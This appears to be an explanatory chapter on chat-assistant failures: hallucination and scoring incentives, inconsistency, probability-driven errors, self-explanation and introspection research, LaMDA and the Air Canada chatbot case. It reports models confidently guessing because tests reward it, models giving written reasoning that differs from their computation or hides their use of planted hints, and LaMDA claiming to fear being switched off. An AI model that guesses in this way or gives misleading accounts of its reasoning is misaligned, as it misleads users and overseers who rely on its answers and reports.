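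Kalai and colleagues reject the common inference from such arguments that finished systems must hallucinate. A program with a table of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would resemble a simple task-built dialogue system and would be very poor at predicting text. The bound applies to calibrated predictors, but developers can train an assistant to decline to answer.

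### Why assistants still guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations after post-training on tests that reward guessing. On most tests, guessing is the best strategy, because "I don't know" scores nothing and a guess might be right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

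They propose that each question state how confident the model must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 60% sure.

| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
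| Ordinary test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | −3.0 |

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive during training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an obscure birthday, with one lucky guess, five wrong dates and two replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so GRPO reinforces the lucky guess and discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong date, because both score 0.125 below average.

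Alongside the paper, OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models answered without searching the web. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

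The incentive argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from scoring. Companies can choose training rewards that differ from public benchmarks, and many already train models to decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another cause. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that lead to "I don't have enough information" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines to answer about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

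The same thing can happen without any tampering if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This error comes from a wrong estimate of what information the model has, so better scoring would help only if it also trained the model to estimate this more accurately. The birthday argument is also limited to arbitrary facts and has little bearing on questions that a model can answer by inference.

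When a system can search the web, the assumption that someone looked up the fact is partly true. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o alone. These models are old, and the test's designers chose questions that GPT-4 models tended to get wrong, so the figures are weak evidence of error rates on everyday questions today, but they do show how much search can help with obscure facts.

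Even then, the model might not search, might find a page that repeats the goldfish myth, or might misreport an accurate page. The reply can sound equally confident in each case. The links and search records that the software displays are better evidence that the model searched than the tone of the answer is.

### Would the answer be the same next time?

If a task-built system looks up a price in a table, a developer can learn a lot from one successful test, because the same request will produce the same answer until someone changes the table or the code. A chat assistant usually samples its replies, so one correct answer shows only that it can answer correctly. An assistant that fails one question in five would still answer every question correctly in 11% of ten-question trials.

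*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes them as 136 families, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The researchers tested 18 models and counted how often each was right on a single try, and how often it stayed right across repeated tries and all the variations.

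| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in four, by family | 100% |
| Correct across repeats and variants, by family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strictest measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The best models could solve every family at least sometimes, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency.

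The exam shows that surprising failures remain, but its figures don't estimate how often models fail at ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to a person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

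Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat itself more exactly, but it doesn't make the repeated answer correct. It also doesn't ensure that a reworded question gets the same answer, because rewording changes the context.

### Improbable answers

A model's errors are also partly predictable from its training. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. Decoding a cipher is such a task, since the rule determines the answer. But a model that predicts text can treat decoding as a problem for Bayes' rule:

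P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(answer) × P(coded message | answer)

For a perfect decoder, the second factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the first doesn't matter. An imperfect decoder gives near misses some probability. Suppose the correct decoding is "She put the kettle on the stole". The network's decoding might make this 1,000 times more likely than "She put the kettle on the stove". If the sentence about the stove is 10,000 times more likely as English, the wrong answer is ten times more likely overall.

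*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the prediction held for GPT-4. The model decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words.

Training for reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on ciphers was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

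McCoy and colleagues had also found that older models struggled with rare versions of common tasks, and o1 improved much more on these. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap between common and rare versions returned on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

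Tests suggest that familiar patterns can still mislead models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found average accuracy of 96% on standard probability problems and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Explicit reasoning generally improved accuracy on the counterintuitive problems, and accuracy fell when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. *BrainBench* (2026) found average accuracy of 40% on brainteasers with an unstated physical constraint. For example, people are usually advised to walk short distances, but someone going to a nearby car wash needs to bring the car.

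Such results become outdated quickly. The website of SimpleBench, a collection of more than 200 trick questions and other everyday reasoning problems, lists a human score of 83.7%, based on only nine people. It also said that this was higher than the score of every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the benchmark's makers have since crossed out that claim.

Tools can avoid this problem when a task follows a fixed rule. If a model writes a program to decode the message and the software runs it, the likelihood of the decoded sentence no longer affects the decoding. The model can still write the wrong program or miscopy the result.

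### Can the assistant report why it said something?

If a user asks "Why did you say that?", the model generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer. Its attention heads can use vectors from the earlier positions, so some information about the original calculation is still available. But pre-training doesn't specifically reward accurate reports of that calculation, and the training text contains many people's explanations of how they did similar things.

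Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a last digit it computed separately. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with its internal calculations. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's features matched the steps it wrote down. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation of which they found no trace. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer. Their method captures only part of what happens in the network, so the model may have done the cosine calculation undetected.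 Working backwards from the hint is stronger evidence that the written steps can differ from the internal calculation.

Behavioural tests show the same problem. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons for choosing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later tests in which models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

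People make similar mistakes. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a system lacks reasoning or self-knowledge altogether, but even a convincing explanation is poor evidence of how the system reached its answer.

Researchers still disagree about whether models have any real access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Some Claude models sometimes reported the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time with the most effective settings.

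*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models. They could detect that something unusual had happened, but they often made up what it was. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to repeat the test on another open model and found no cases that met Lindsey's strict criteria.

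Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's test had only normal and altered trials, so a model could pass by noticing that its state was unusual, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations directly. Four open models frequently reported an injection in this condition too, even though their instructions explained how the two differed.

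Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal vectors. A simple classifier given only the initial vectors of the input words did at least as well. The models could therefore have predicted these labels from the text alone, without access to their own states.

Other evidence is more favourable to models' self-reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text it locates the intervention, so these reports depend causally on the model's internal state. Training also helps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuned models detected injected concepts up to 95.5% of the time and named 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on, with no false alarms.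 *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that models trained to predict their own behaviour predict it better than other models can.

This evidence makes it plausible that a model can report some facts about itself, particularly after training to do so, but it doesn't show that an assistant can explain why it gave a particular medical or legal answer. If the answer depended on tools, the software's log records the searches, calculations and database changes that were made, so a user or auditor can check them without relying on the model's account.

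### Is someone speaking?

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit a conversational program with understanding. It can occur even in people who know they are using a program. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

The ELIZA effect describes how people react to programs, so it isn't evidence of what a given program can do. Dismissing a modern assistant as another ELIZA is as large a mistake as taking ELIZA for a therapist. ELIZA produced "I" because Weizenbaum had typed it into a reassembly rule, whereas a chat assistant produces "I" because its training made that a likely word for the character it writes. The network behind the assistant can also plan some rhymes and infer that Dallas is in Texas.

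The best-known case involving a language model is LaMDA, which Google trained largely on dialogue. In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient and published an edited transcript of several conversations. The model's replies included claims that it was "in fact, a person" and that it feared being turned off. Google said that the evidence did not support Lemoine's claim, placed him on leave and dismissed him in July.

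The transcript is weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient because the questions made claims of sentience likely. Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. Agreement is a natural continuation of a dialogue that starts that way. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said the reporter had treated LaMDA like a robot and so got a robot's answers, which is also what we would expect if LaMDA conditioned its answers on the context.

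We can't learn from either answer whether LaMDA had experiences. A model trained on human writing can produce a moving description of fear whether or not it feels any, and post-training can just as easily make an assistant deny having feelings. The answers do show that the speaker's apparent character depended on the conversation.

Post-training now gives assistants a steadier character, and stored notes can carry details from one chat to the next. These changes make the impression of a continuing speaker more accurate in some respects, but an assistant can still promise things it can't do. A person would take "I'll check with the warehouse and email you tomorrow" as a commitment. Nothing will happen after the reply unless the software can schedule the task, contact the warehouse and send email.

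### Expecting the old failures

Experience with phone menus and scripted chatbots can also mislead people about language models. They may type keywords instead of explaining a complicated problem, because older systems failed on long sentences. They may also rely on messages like "I'm sorry, I didn't understand" to spot errors, although a language model can produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

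| Situation | Scripted or slot-filling system | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Often rejects or misreads it | Usually copes |
| Question outside its scope | Usually rejects it or repeats a menu | May decline, answer correctly or invent an answer |
| Same question asked twice | Same reply unless the rules or data have changed | Wording and sometimes substance may differ |
| Developer finds a wrong answer | Corrects the stored text or rule | Changes the prompt, documents or training, then tests many versions of the question |

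The last row matters when a company has to fix a mistake. A scripted system that gives the wrong refund period probably gives it to everyone who triggers the same reply, and the company can fix the error by correcting one sentence. A language model might give the wrong period to one customer in fifty, so a few correct answers after a repair don't show that the repair worked.

### What kind of chatbot did Air Canada have?

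A Canadian case from 2024 has become a standard example of AI hallucination. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of $1,640.36, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

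In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

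Lawyers' commentaries treated Air Canada's chatbot as AI. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is subtitled "A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot", and Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* has a headline about a refund policy that the airline's "chatbot fabricated". But the tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and described chatbots only as automated systems that respond to a user's input.

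The conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, when most customer service chatbots still used scripts or selected prepared answers. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The timing and the planned update are consistent with a badly written stored reply, but the chatbot could still have used a language model, since companies could already build products on GPT-3 and can update those products too.

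The case is therefore good evidence of how one tribunal assigned responsibility for a chatbot's statements, but not of how often language models invent policies. If the reply was a stored sentence, a staff member wrote or approved the error, and any other customer who triggered it would have received the same false promise.
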